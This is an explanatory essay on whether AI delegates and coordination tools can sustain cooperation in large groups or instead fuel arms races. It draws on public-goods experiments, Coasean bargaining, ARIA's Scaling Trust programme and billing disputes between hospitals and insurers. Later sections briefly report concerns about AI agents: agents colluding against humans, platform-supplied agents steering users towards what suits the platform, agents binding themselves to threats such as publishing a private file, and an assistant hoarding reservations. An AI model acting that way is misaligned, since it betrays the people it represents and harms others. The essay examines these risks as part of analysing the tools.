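# Can AI coordination tools sustain cooperation in large groups, or do they entrench competition?

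## Why cooperation gets harder as groups grow

AI coordination tools help people communicate, negotiate, judge one another's conduct or enforce agreements. Some serve a whole group, for instance by summarising what thousands of members want. Others, called AI delegates, negotiate or act for one person or organisation. The question is whether such tools can sustain cooperation in groups too large for members to all know one another, or whether they mostly intensify competition over scarce things. Both answers draw on older work in game theory, economics and biology on why cooperation that comes easily to four people often fails among four hundred.

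### Cooperation problems and coordination problems

The usual model of failed cooperation is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) opens with a prosecutor who holds two bank robbers in separate cells and offers each the same terms. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole. If both stay silent, both get a token sentence for possessing firearms. Each robber does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if they both stayed silent than if they both confessed.

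The general form of the prisoner's dilemma requires only that four payoffs be ordered T > R > P > S. Each player gets R when both cooperate and P when both defect (refuse to cooperate). When only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. A player always gets more by defecting, because it yields T instead of R against a cooperator and P instead of S against a defector. In the encyclopedia's second example, Bill has a blue cap and wants a red one, Rose has a red cap and wants a blue one, and each would most like to end up with both. A simple swap between strangers has the same structure as the prisoners' choice, unless something makes both sides deliver.

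A social dilemma is a situation in which each person gains by not cooperating, yet everyone does better if everyone cooperates. It can involve two people or two million. A free rider enjoys the shared benefit without contributing to it.

In Rousseau's story of the stag hunt, hunters can catch a deer only if each keeps to his post, but any of them may run off after a passing hare. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, treats the story as a prototype of the social contract. In the version in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, two hunters who both stay get 2 each, a hunter who goes for the hare gets 1 whatever the other does, and a hunter who stays alone gets 0. A hunter who is sure the other will stay has no reason to leave. Hunters leave because they doubt each other, whereas players in the prisoner's dilemma are tempted to defect even when they expect the other to cooperate.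 Game theorists call the stag hunt a coordination problem and the prisoner's dilemma a cooperation problem.

*Evolution and the Social Contract* (Skyrms, 2009) shows how a small change can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Two men sit side by side in a rowing boat with one oar each. If only one rows, the boat goes in circles, so each wants to row if the other will, which makes it a stag hunt. If they instead sit one behind the other, each with his own pair of oars, and neither is in a hurry to reach the shore, each would rather sit idle whether or not the other rows. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma.

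In the boat with one oar each, the message "I will row" may be enough, because the sender gains nothing by lying. In the other boat, the same message has very little credibility, because the sender wants his companion to row but would prefer to rest whatever his companion does. A tool that only carries messages can therefore solve the first problem but not the second.

### The arithmetic of a shared good

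The public goods game extends the prisoner's dilemma to any number of players. Each of n players holds 1 unit and either contributes it to a common pot or keeps it. The experimenter multiplies the pot by k and splits it equally among all n players, contributors or not. If c players contribute, the payoffs are:

- to a contributor: k × c / n
- to a non-contributor: k × c / n + 1

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on this version with k = 2 and found that selfish strategies came to dominate in larger groups. Whatever the group's size, everyone ends with 2 if all contribute and with 1 if nobody does. But contributors get back only k/n of what they put in, and this share shrinks as the group grows.

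| Players | Giver's own return on 1 unit | Net cost of giving | Contributors needed for givers to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 64 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 32 |
| 256 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 128 |

A giver needs only one other giver to break even in the group of four, but needs 127 others in the group of 256.

The economist Mancur Olson made this argument famous in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He reasoned that each member of a large group gets so little of the benefit of their own contribution that hardly anyone will contribute. A small group can avoid this problem because one member may gain enough to make providing the good alone worthwhile, which means that k/n is above 1 in the formula.

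*When is bigger better?* (Powers and Lehmann, 2016), a review of how group size affects helping in animals and people, explains that the giver's own benefit falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is group size, only if each extra helper adds as much as the one before. Real goods seldom work that way. A second meerkat on lookout does not double the chance of spotting a predator. Bark beetles, by contrast, must attack a conifer in large numbers to overcome its resin, so each additional beetle makes the others more useful until the group reaches that threshold. For goods like this, helpers benefit most in medium-sized groups. The return from helping eventually falls for all shared goods as groups grow, because space, food or another resource runs short.

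The formula also leaves out the kind of good people share. A good is scarce when people want more of it than there is. It is rival when one person's use leaves less for others, as with fish but not with a radio broadcast. A common-pool resource, such as a fishery, is a shared stock that each user can deplete for the others. A positional good's value depends on having more of it than others have, as with a high place in a ranking, so not everyone can gain. In the public goods game, cooperation raises every player's payoff from 1 to 2, but a hundred applicants for ten posts cannot all get one by cooperating, though an agreement might stop them from spending money to outdo one another.

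### What people do in large groups

Experiments on group size must hold either the multiplier k or each person's return, k/n, constant as the group grows. Fixing k makes each person's return shrink, while fixing the return makes the total value of a contribution grow. Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, compared the two approaches in groups of 4 and 10. Larger groups contributed less when the return per person fell, but group size alone had no such effect.

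*Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) extended the comparison to groups of 40 and 100, in 87 experiments with 1,908 participants. In each of ten rounds, students divided 50 tokens between a private account, which paid them one cent a token, and a group account, which paid every member a fixed fraction of a cent for each token anyone put in. The laboratories could not seat 100 people, so in most sessions students logged in over several days and earned extra course credit instead of cash. Anyone who missed a round counted as giving nothing. When each token in the group account paid every member 0.30 cents, groups of 40 and 100 gave more than groups of 4 and 10. At 0.75 cents, size made no visible difference. Contributions were even higher in three further sessions of 40 people with cash payments, so the extra credit does not explain the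 result.

That result counts strongly against the idea that group size alone discourages contributions. But a return of 0.30 multiplies a contribution by 1.2 in a group of 4 and by 30 in a group of 100. If everyone contributed everything, each member would earn 10 cents more per round in the small group, and $14.50 more in the large one, than if nobody contributed. This design fits goods such as clean air, which serve a hundred people as well as they serve four. When Isaac and colleagues cut the return to 0.03 in groups of 40, which lowered the multiplier to 1.2, contributions fell substantially over the ten rounds.

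*The Logic of Collective Action Revisited*, by Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues, tested Olson's theory more directly, with returns close to zero. In linked laboratories at four German universities, 5,160 people played ten-round games for cash in groups of 8 to 100. Groups of 100 with a return of 0.04 gave an average of 22.8% of their money, not significantly different from the 26.9% given by groups of 8 with a return of 0.25. Weimann and colleagues conclude that Olson was wrong.

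In those two treatments, though, the multiplier (group size times return per person) is 4 for the large groups and 2 for the small ones. Comparing the treatments by multiplier is stricter.

| Multiplier k | Average contribution, by group size |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 20 people: 12.0%; 30 people: 10.3%; 60 people: 11.1% |
| 2 | 8 people: 26.9%; 100 people: 13.4% |
| 2.4 | 40 people: 19.0%; 60 people: 20.2% |
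| 3.6 | 30 people: 25.6%; 60 people: 26.0% |

Group size hardly affected giving between 20 and 60 people. At a multiplier of 3.6, giving stayed the same even when the giver's own return halved from 0.12 to 0.06. At the multiplier of 2 used in the arithmetic above, however, giving fell by half between groups of 8 and groups of 100. Olson therefore seems too pessimistic about whether members of large groups will give anything, but right that a group of 100 can do worse than a group of 8 when the pot grows no faster than the number of people sharing it.

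Weimann and colleagues suggest that people give more when it is obvious that everyone gains from giving. They measure this by the gap between the return per person and 1/n, where n is the group size. Below 1/n, a contribution costs the group more than it yields. In most of their regressions, this gap predicted contributions better than the rival measures did. If they are right, simply making the common gain plain to everyone might raise contributions, but this is a guess because their experiments varied the payoffs and not the presentation.

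The decline over time is much less in doubt. Giving fell from the first round to the last in all of their treatments, and by round ten it stood between 2.8% and 18.3%. Even in the small groups of 8, it fell from 41.8% to 12.6%. Isaac and colleagues ran two groups of ten for 40 rounds, and contributions fell from 57.5% to 6.8%. It is apparently not so hard to get strangers to start cooperating, but groups of every size had trouble keeping it up when members saw only a group total or average.

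### Why repeated dealing stops working

Two people who expect to meet again can escape the prisoner's dilemma if each helps for as long as the other does. Biologists call this direct reciprocity. In a group, members can't withhold help from only the cheater, because a member who stops contributing also hurts everyone who did not cheat.

In Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's 1988 model, which Powers and Lehmann summarise, players follow rules of the form "help if at least x of the others helped last time". When groups form at random, the only such rule that can persist once it is common is the one that requires help from all the others. Under a laxer rule, a member can do better by free riding. But the strict rule can hardly become common in the first place, because it needs at least one group in which every member already follows it. If one person in ten follows it, a random group of four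 consists entirely of followers once in 10,000 draws, and a group of ten once in ten billion. Henrich and Boyd (2001) put the practical limit at about ten members, unless the members are very close kin.

Mistakes make matters worse. Suppose that every member means to cooperate but slips 1% of the time, through illness, a lost message or a misread instruction. The chance that a round passes without any slip is 0.99 multiplied by itself n times:

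| Members | Chance of a round without a slip | Average wait for the first slip |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.96 | about 25 rounds |
| 64 | 0.53 | about 2 rounds |
| 256 | 0.08 | about 1 round |

If a group keeps cooperating only when every member cooperates, 256 well-meaning people would probably stop after the first round. A stag hunt that needs every hunter has the same problem at that size. A hunter who stays at their post earns a share worth 2 only if everyone else stays too, which averages about 0.15, while leaving to catch a hare earns 1.

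In *Revisiting 'The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups'*, Takezawa objects to the strict rule as a harsh assumption, since people need not quit at the first disappointment. They can give a little less when the group's average contribution drops and a little more when it rises. Takezawa finds that this one change alters Boyd and Richerson's results significantly. A graded response copes better with accidental lapses because one lapse among 256 people barely moves the average, but for the same reason it barely punishes a single deliberate free rider.

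Memory sets another limit. Powers and Lehmann cite an experiment in which people had to remember whether each of 15 group members had cooperated last time, and they were wrong 24% of the time. Someone who remembered half the group correctly and guessed at random for the rest would have about the same error rate.

The better-known claim about memory is Dunbar's number. In the early 1990s, the anthropologist Robin Dunbar used the relationship between group size and the relative size of the neocortex (the outer layer of the brain) in other primates to estimate that humans can maintain about 150 stable relationships. Burgess and Dunbar (2025) still defend the figure in *A Quantitative Model Of Trust as a Predictor of Social Group Sizes*, and place it in a series of widening circles of 5, 15, 50 and 150 people.

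Dunbar's estimate of 150 is very uncertain. In *'Dunbar's number' deconstructed*, Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021) redid the calculation with more data and current statistical methods. One family of methods gave averages between 69 and 109, with 95% confidence intervals running from 4 to 520. Another gave averages between 16 and 42, with intervals from 2 to 336. Dunbar replied that they should have fitted the line by a different method. They answered in The Conversation's *Why we dispute Dunbar's number* that his preferred method gives about 290, not 150. They conclude that no comparison with other primates can yield a limit for humans, and the wide intervals support that conclusion.

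Large groups face this difficulty whatever the exact figure is. A group of 150 contains 11,175 pairs of people, and a group of 1,500 contains more than a million. Nobody can follow what happens in every pair, regardless of neocortex size.

### What large societies use instead of acquaintance

Millions of strangers cooperate every day, which Powers and Lehmann attribute to institutions, the rules people make to govern their own dealings, often with sanctions attached. The political economist Elinor Ostrom documented villages that made such rules for their own pastures and fisheries. Law changes the payoffs because a trader who cheats may have to answer to a court. Money lets people settle at once, so nobody has to remember who owes whom. A firm reduces the number of separate bargains by giving each employee one contract with the employer. With 150 employees, that makes 150 relationships to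 manage, compared with 11,175 if every pair dealt with each other separately. Published ratings let buyers judge a seller whom none of their friends has met.

All of these reduce transaction costs, which are the costs of finding partners, negotiating a deal and enforcing it, but they also cost something to run. Some hope AI can lower these costs. *What can we learn from a billion agents?*, a preprint from the MIT Media Lab, lists writing, railway timetables and internet protocols as earlier steps beyond what people could arrange face to face, and proposes AI agents as the next. It treats Dunbar's number as settled, though its argument doesn't depend on that number. The work that AI tools might take over falls under communication, reputation and enforcement.

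Communication means finding out what many people want, passing offers between them and telling each person what the others intend to do. It helps most when the obstacle to cooperation is doubt about whether others will cooperate, as in the stag hunt.

Reputation addresses the memory problem. Indirect reciprocity is cooperation that lasts because people help those with good reputations, including people they have never dealt with. In a simple model that Powers and Lehmann describe, this cooperation lasts only if the chance of knowing a partner's record exceeds the giver's loss divided by the receiver's gain. If the giver loses 1 and the receiver gains 4, people must know the record more than a quarter of the time. In simulations where ten random members saw each act, helping was stable in groups of 20 but very rare in groups of 100, because ten witnesses are a smaller share of a larger group.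 A tool that recorded every act could in principle remove that limit.

Enforcement directly reduces the temptation to free ride. In the public goods game with k = 2 and 64 players, a free rider saves 0.97 a round, so a certain fine of 1 is enough to make contributing the better choice. The fine need not grow with the group, since the saving is still only 0.99 with 256 players. Detecting free riders is harder. If inspectors catch one in ten, the fine has to be about ten times as large. Powers and Lehmann add that a fixed punishment budget takes less from each offender as the number of offenders grows. A budget that takes 5 from each of two free riders takes only 0.50 from each of twenty, which is less than each one saves, so free riding is again the better choice.

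## The case that AI tools can extend cooperation to large groups

Even with courts, money and firms, many agreements that would leave everyone better off cost more to arrange than they are worth. Optimists about AI coordination tools argue that AI delegates can find partners, negotiate and check compliance for a tiny fraction of today's cost. Thousands of people could then reach agreements where they now have a crude rule or no rule at all.

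### Deals that cost more to make than they are worth

The first premise comes from the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that firms exist because using markets is costly. He later argued that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict without a regulator.

Suppose a builder would earn £300 from a noisy day's work that costs the neighbour £200 in lost business. If the neighbour has a right to quiet, the builder can pay £250 for permission, and both come out £50 ahead. If the builder has a right to make noise, the neighbour would have to offer more than £300 to avoid a £200 loss, which isn't worth it. The work goes ahead in both cases, and the right only affects who bears the cost.

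If the same £200 of harm is spread over 100 neighbours, at £2 each, the work still brings in £100 more than the harm it does, but the builder has to find, persuade and pay 100 people. If each takes £5 of effort, bargaining costs £500, so nobody attempts it and the street ends up with either a ban or no rule. If software can do this for 1p a neighbour, bargaining costs £1, and the builder can pay everyone £2.50 and still keep £49. This assumes that all 100 neighbours report their losses honestly and that nobody holds out for more.

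In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect AI agents to become able to do all of this work, from learning prices to monitoring compliance, at very low cost. No one has yet measured a fall in cost from £5 to 1p for a whole agreement among many people, so the size of the saving is still a forecast.

### A price for driving down the street

*Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, an essay by Seb Krier, makes the optimistic case most fully. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. Governments usually step in where private bargaining costs too much, but Krier objects that officials cannot know what each household knows about itself. A ban on diesel vans, for example, treats a street with an asthmatic child like any other street, and an essential trip like a frivolous one.

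In his main example, an agent plans a delivery truck's route. Each resident's agent posts a price for entering their street, and the truck's agent compares the total with the cost of a detour. If 50 households ask for 2p each, the truck pays the £1 if the detour would cost £1.50, but takes the detour if it would cost 60p. If a neighbour in labour needs the fastest road to hospital, the other agents drop their prices to zero. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), the thesis of a British research programme, borrows the example and says that nobody today would draft a contract over £0.02 of pollution.

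Krier compares the result to a correlated equilibrium, in which players do better by following a shared signal, as drivers do at a traffic light. That comparison fits a stag hunt better than it fits the truck example. As in a prisoner's dilemma, the truck company saves money by driving through without paying, so an enforceable contract is needed to make it pay.

Krier expects the same tools to help people who are now too scattered to organise. If a factory's owners proposed to raise its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could immediately form a coalition and name one price for accepting the pollution. Each agent would have to report only to the coalition, so the residents would not need to negotiate across the nearly 50 million pairs among them. Krier thinks a multinational is more likely to get away with a polluting plant in a Brazilian favela than in the Hamptons, and a coalition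 would give the favela's residents a bargaining position too.

In this scheme, willingness to pay decides commercial matters such as delivery routes, while each person gets an equal vote on community values. Krier gives neighbourhood character as an example of a matter for equal votes, but he also describes a developer buying homeowners' consent to an ugly building, which seems to let money decide a question of neighbourhood character. Agents may be able to switch easily between payment and voting, as he says, but someone still has to decide which applies, and a rich developer and a poor tenant would probably choose differently.

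### Rights, wealth and the state

Before anyone can bargain over clean air, someone has to decide whether residents have a right to it or drivers have a right to pollute. Krier calls this a constitutional choice that agents cannot make. He would start from the rights that courts have built up over centuries and leave changes to democratic politics. He hopes agents can also improve democratic politics by representing citizens in continuous deliberation.

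He also concedes that who starts with the rights affects more than who pays. People tend to demand more for giving up a right than they would pay to acquire it, and they can pay only what they have. The builder's neighbour might demand at least £350 to give up a right to quiet but be able to pay only £150 for one. The £300 job then stops if the neighbour starts with the right to quiet and goes ahead if the builder starts with the right to make noise, however easy it is to bargain. In his own example, a poor farmer sells pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory because the farmer needs cash now.

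Krier suggests that governments or charities provide basic agents to people who cannot afford them, as they provide public defenders. He also suggests giving citizens vouchers, like Sweden's school vouchers, or an allowance of computing power to spend as they like. He expects the cost of agents to fall towards zero as the technology spreads. These proposals would help poor people who would otherwise have worse agents or none. They would do much less for the farmer, who would negotiate more skilfully but would still need the cash.

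Some harms should have no price. Krier accepts that bargaining agents can do little about a person who intends to release a pathogen, because that person is not looking for a deal. He leaves such cases to the state, which should forbid actions that create catastrophic risks, enforce contracts and protect basic rights. He calls the state in this role a "framework guarantor", as opposed to a central planner. He acknowledges that a state can break its own promises, and he hopes that public records of agreements and automated audits would discourage this.

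### Matching thousands of people

Shahidi and colleagues give economic reasons to expect gains from AI agents in ordinary markets. People hurry to finish negotiations because their time is scarce. An AI agent is limited by computing power instead, so it can run many negotiations at once and continue them for longer. In one of their examples, an agent starts negotiating a summer 2027 rental in January 2026.

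Proponents also cite evidence from hiring. One study found that job seekers can get better outcomes when an AI system interviews them than when a person does, and another found that algorithmic help with application writing raised hiring rates. Both results concern one applicant dealing with one employer, so they are good evidence that AI can act as a go-between but weak evidence that thousands of people can use it to reach a joint agreement.

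Proponents' best example for large groups is a matching method that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Every job seeker applies to their first choice. Each employer provisionally keeps the best applicants it has room for and rejects the others, who apply to their next choice. This repeats until no rejected applicant has an acceptable employer left to try. The outcome is stable, meaning that no job seeker and employer would both prefer each other to the match they got. Job seekers also gain nothing by misstating their preferences.

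The method requires everyone to rank their options, which has kept it out of many markets. With 1,000 job seekers and 1,000 jobs, complete rankings on both sides would contain two million entries. Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to work out such rankings from each person's written description of what they want. In this case the obstacle is the effort of communicating, which AI is well suited to reduce, though better matching doesn't create more jobs.

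Agents may also make it safe to ask certain questions. A job applicant may avoid asking about maternity leave for fear of what the employer will infer. If both sides commit their agents in advance to ask every legally permitted question and pass on only the relevant answers, the employer can't infer anything about the applicant from the question.

Lowering transaction costs can also do harm. A reader commenting on Krier's essay objects that some of these costs are useful because people's willingness to bear them reveals what they want or can do. Shahidi and colleagues describe the same problem in hiring, where AI makes tailoring an application almost effortless and employers receive so many that they find it harder to pick the right candidate. The researchers leave the net effect of agents on welfare as an open empirical question.

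### Six tools and how close they are

*Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, a set of proposals from the research organisation Forethought, breaks the broad vision into tools that someone could start to build. The table lists them in their original order, roughly from most to least achievable with present technology.

| Tool | How it would work | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| Fast facilitation | An AI system interviews 3 to 300 people privately, maps their disagreements and revises a proposal to win the broadest support | Fairly; similar systems already exist |
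| Automated negotiation | Each side's AI delegate bargains through a neutral mediator that keeps both sides' secrets | For low stakes; high stakes need better security and more loyal agents |
| Easy arbitration | An AI adjudicator reads the contract, gathers evidence, explains its ruling and releases the money, with appeal to humans | Basic versions only; AI struggles with conflicting evidence about physical events |
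| Background networking | Software profiles what each user wants and offers, then looks for promising matches | Technically yes; privacy remains a hard problem |
| Structured transparency for oversight | AI compares an institution's public claims with its internal records and flags mismatches | Largely, where overseers already have the data; wider access may need new laws |
| Confidential monitoring | An AI auditor inspects one party's records, reports the answers to agreed questions and deletes the data | Not for the most useful versions, which need very high reliability |

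These are informed guesses rather than trial results. The most achievable tool helps people understand one another, and the least achievable helps them check that others have kept their promises. Current technology therefore seems closer to solving stag hunts than prisoner's dilemmas. Even the design for fast facilitation covers groups of only up to 300, which is twice Dunbar's limit of 150 but far short of the 10,000 residents around the factory.

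Forethought wants to speed up only some versions of these tools, because better coordination also helps people who coordinate against everyone else. Price-fixing firms, criminals and coup plotters would all benefit from a confidential way to find partners and verify promises. Automated enforcement might also displace the social habits that now reward people for behaving well, and so make them more selfish.

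Several of these judgements depend on openness. Forethought sees little potential for misuse in transparent facilitation, or in widely available software that predicts how a constitution or company charter could go wrong. The same software could help a small group exploit loopholes if nobody else had it. Confidential tools are harder to judge, since the secrecy that lets two rivals verify a treaty would also protect a cartel. Forethought has not settled which versions of the tools are best, but it still expects careful projects to do more good than harm, partly because society could use the tools to organise against such abuses and partly because someone will almost certainly build them anyway.

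### A public programme for secure agreements

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research, has put nearly £50 million into its Scaling Trust programme. The programme thesis divides the problem into alignment (agents that follow their users' preferences), intelligence (agents capable enough for the task) and coordination (agents that can deal with others who may be hostile or dishonest). ARIA leaves the first two mainly to industry and concentrates on coordination, where it thinks progress is possible even with "stupid" and "misaligned" agents.

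The programme relies on zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data, and on secure hardware, which protects a computation from outside interference. ARIA considers secure hardware practical today for lower-stakes dealings, while zero-knowledge proofs give stronger guarantees but are still too slow for many uses.

These techniques would let AI agents make promises that others can check, which people cannot easily do. If you show someone a confidential file, you have to trust them to forget it, but an agent could prove that it had erased the file. A borrower could then show a lender's agent a full financial history and know that it was gone after the decision. Agents could also inspect each other's code, or commit to a future action in a way that others can verify.

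By late 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed seven tools projects and two theory teams. The theory teams are investigating whether designers can build confidentiality into AI itself, and how models might learn to produce checkable proofs along with their answers. One tools project embeds watermarks in robots' movements. Another, Dovetail, works on automating the design of rules for interaction. In *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, Dovetail's leader, Marro, describes an earlier ARIA-funded study of negotiation and contract enforcement between language-model agents that don't trust each other.

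*Announcing the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI)* (Kleppmann, 2026) describes a manufacturer whose agent is looking for a supplier. Another agent offers the right component, but the two companies have never dealt with each other, and the offer may be a fraud. At present the manufacturer might fly someone out to inspect the factory. The centre, which received £2.4 million, hopes that the supplier's agent can instead prove how the factory made the component without exposing trade secrets.

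Cryptography by itself can only prove relationships between numbers. CCTI's *Trust infrastructure for AI agents* therefore proposes binding data to their sources and combining the attested data into proofs about a company's production, emissions or finances. These proofs are only as reliable as the sources. If someone feeds a sensor the wrong material, the proof will be valid but based on a false reading.

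The programme also includes a competition in the Arena, which ARIA's *Scaling Trust* web page describes as a physical space in Britain where AI agents will run organisations in a small economy, trading, operating machines and selling real products. Some teams will try to run successful organisations, while others will earn rewards for finding weaknesses. The programme's funding page shows that ARIA first planned to open the Arena in the third quarter of 2026 and now expects to open it in early 2027. Until it opens, the programme will lack the main test of its central claim, that agents with these tools can cooperate securely among adversaries.

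ARIA itself warns that agents that master cryptography might collude against humans, that machine-readable records of the physical world might lead to surveillance, and that inequality will grow if only some people can use the tools.

### Bargaining, loyalty and enforcement

The optimists' case holds only if bargaining still works among thousands of people, AI agents keep acting in the interests of the people they represent, and the agents' agreements can be enforced.

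Krier's example of the ugly building shows why large groups struggle to reach a deal. The developer needs every homeowner's consent, so any one of them can hold out for an absurd sum. Krier proposes a bargaining club in which each member privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns the entries into a single take-it-or-leave-it price. He argues that members then do best by answering honestly, because exaggerating can prevent the deal and everyone receives the same price anyway.

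For members who keep exaggerating, he would add a tax on the value they claim. At 1%, someone who valued a home at $10 million to block the project would owe $100,000 a year. He describes these clubs as voluntary, but a determined holdout has no reason to join one that taxes holding out. Forethought is also less confident about honesty. Impossibility theorems about bargaining lead it to expect that people will sometimes gain by misleading even a neutral mediator, and it hopes only to make this rare or unprofitable.

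In Krier's account, an agent serves its user within limits set first by the law and then by the terms of the company that supplies it. He trusts competition to keep agents loyal, since users can easily leave a bad one. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring with them from agents that a platform lends out, as a bowling alley lends shoes. A platform's own agent may have better data and work more smoothly on its site, but it may also steer users towards what suits the platform. But users can only leave a disloyal agent if they notice the disloyalty, and someone whose agent settles thousands of 2p deals will check very few of them.

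A faithful agent can also misunderstand its user. Shahidi and colleagues observe that a person selling a house mostly cares about price and speed, while a buyer may also care about schools, commuting time, safety, layout and much else. Small errors can add up more when more of these factors matter. An agent therefore has more room for error in judging what its user wants from the character of a neighbourhood than in negotiating the fee for diesel fumes, which is a fairly simple case.

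If a truck company refuses to pay, Krier's scheme relies on the courts as a last resort. But no resident will sue over 2p, and he accepts that enforcing some contracts might cost more than they are worth. He suggests using reputation systems and automated escrow, in which a third party holds the money until someone meets the agreed condition. Escrow suits the truck because a camera can record whether it entered the street. It is harder to use for a factory's promise to limit its emissions, because the evidence is in the factory's own records and the residents would need the kind of confidential monitoring that Forethought considers furthest from ready.

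## The case that the same tools entrench competition

Every AI delegate in the optimists' examples works for someone, and pessimists expect people to use better delegates to beat their rivals as well as to make deals with them. They argue that competitors will have to buy better delegates just to keep up, that users will copy whichever delegates win, that institutions will stop needing people's cooperation, and that nobody will be able to slow down unless others do too. These arguments rest on different premises, so refuting one would not necessarily refute the others.

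*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong when many AI systems interact, distinguishes miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In miscoordination, agents want the same outcome but fail to reach it. In one simulation, one driving model had learned to make way for ambulances by moving right and another by moving left, and together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 trials. Conflict arises among agents whose goals only partly overlap. It covers any outcome that could be improved for someone without making anyone else worse off, from a war to an overfished lake. Collusion is usually secret cooperation at other people's expense, such as price-fixing.

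According to the survey, miscoordination should become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating, but conflict may get worse because more capable agents are also better at pursuing selfish aims. AI could also resolve conflicts by finding compromises or monitoring agreements. The survey deliberately omits most of the benefits of having many agents, so it cannot show which effect is larger.

### Better agents in the same contest

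One of the survey's examples is an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. If 40 people do this in a town with 40 restaurants, they make 1,600 reservations for 40 meals. Anyone who tries to book a single table may find everything full and need such an assistant too.

The same thing can happen when companies compete for a fixed prize. Suppose ten suppliers want one contract, which will earn the winner £100,000 before the cost of bidding. Each supplier's chance of winning is its share of the total effort put into the ten bids. Because people prepare the bids, doubling the effort costs four times as much, as staff have to work late and the firm has to hire outsiders. Each supplier ends up spending £4,500 for one chance in ten. If one supplier doubled its effort, its chance would rise to two in eleven, which is worth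 about £8,200 more but costs £13,500 more.

Now suppose an AI agent can do three times as much work for the same £4,500, and any further work is charged at the same rate. The first supplier to buy one has a 25% chance of winning, worth £25,000 instead of £10,000. Once all ten suppliers have one, each is back to a 10% chance. But extra work no longer gets more expensive as a supplier does more of it, so they all put more work into their bids until each spends £9,000.

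| | People prepare the bids | All ten use agents |
|---|---|---|
| Effort per supplier | 1 | 6 |
| Spending per supplier | £4,500 | £9,000 |
| Chance of winning | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Average profit after bidding costs | £5,500 | £1,000 |

All ten would be better off with the old arrangement, but none can return to it alone. A supplier that went back to its old level of effort would have a 1-in-55 chance of winning, worth about £1,800, but would still spend £4,500.

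Economists call this a Tullock contest. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) shows that equal contestants together spend a share of the prize equal to (1/γ) × (N − 1)/N, where N is the number of contestants and γ measures how steeply costs rise with effort (2 for the staff and 1 for the agents). The formula does not include the price of effort, so if the agents had only made work cheaper, and doubling the effort still cost four times as much, the suppliers would have spent the same £4,500 on more elaborate bids. The arms-race argument therefore holds only if agents are both cheaper and easier to scale up than staff.

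A bigger prize helps the suppliers much less than more prizes do. With agents, they spend 90% of the contract's value, so it would have to be worth £550,000 before they were as well off as they were without agents. If the agents instead find ten contracts of £100,000, one for each supplier, nobody has to outbid anyone, and each supplier keeps £91,000 after spending £9,000 on its agent. Frankel and Kartik also study contests in which people spend money to prove their quality, and find that more rivals increase the share of the prize that is wasted, while more prizes reduce it.

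Some of this spending may be worthwhile, because a contest can reveal who is best. In Frankel and Kartik's model of a labour market, employers invest more in workers they believe have high ability. In one version, workers spend half their gains proving their ability. The contest is still better than treating everyone as average if ability varies enough, which in that version means that its standard deviation is larger than its mean.

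Research grants and university places are limited, so one applicant's gain tends to come at another's expense. *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (2026) mentions a surge in funding proposals that people have linked to AI. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) models research assistants competing for places in graduate school. In the model, when a professor uses AI to increase one assistant's output, every other assistant's chances fall, so all the professors adopt it and end up worse off. Nobody has yet shown that this result describes real admissions.

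### Hospitals against insurers

American hospitals and insurers may already be in such an arms race. Hospitals use AI to code and bill for treatment, and insurers use it to review and refuse claims. KFF's *The AI Arms Race in Administrative Health Care* (2026) leaves open whether this lowers spending or only speeds up their disputes. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of insurers, estimates that AI-assisted coding helped add $942 million to its members' costs between 2023 and 2025. It links about 70% of that to secondary diagnoses, such as anaemia after bowel surgery, and found no matching change in care, according to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026).

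The American Hospital Association answers that the analysis lacks context. Emerson (2026) reports in *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war* that hospitals say they are the ones losing. LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* that companies that make billing tools blame the billing system instead of AI.

All of these parties have money at stake. The $942 million is also a transfer from insurers to hospitals, so it doesn't measure what the contest costs. A better test would compare what both sides spend on billing and review with what insurers pay and how patients fare. If the arms-race argument is right, this spending will rise while payments and patients' health stay roughly the same. If hospitals really have gained $942 million, the two sides' efforts have not yet cancelled each other out.

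### Who controls the agents

The economist David Rothschild worries more about the companies that supply agents. In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, a comment on the work of Shahidi and colleagues, he agrees with them that an agent supplied by a business tends to serve that business. Platforms can also restrict which agents can communicate, which makes it harder for customers to leave and lets the platform keep more of the gains from trade. Transaction costs could then stay high because these companies profit from them.

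Rothschild describes a "bad place" in which businesses pay for access to customers regardless of what the customers want. They fight over a fixed amount of attention, as the ten suppliers fight over one contract. In the "good place", businesses spend their advertising money on better products, which creates value. Rothschild does not predict an arms race, and favours open markets in which consumers bring their own agents.

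ARIA hopes secure commitments will make agents' promises credible, but they could also make agents' threats credible. An agent that can bind itself to pay on delivery can also bind itself to publish a private file unless someone pays. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that people can also use commitments defensively, for instance by binding themselves never to pay.

### Copying the agents that win

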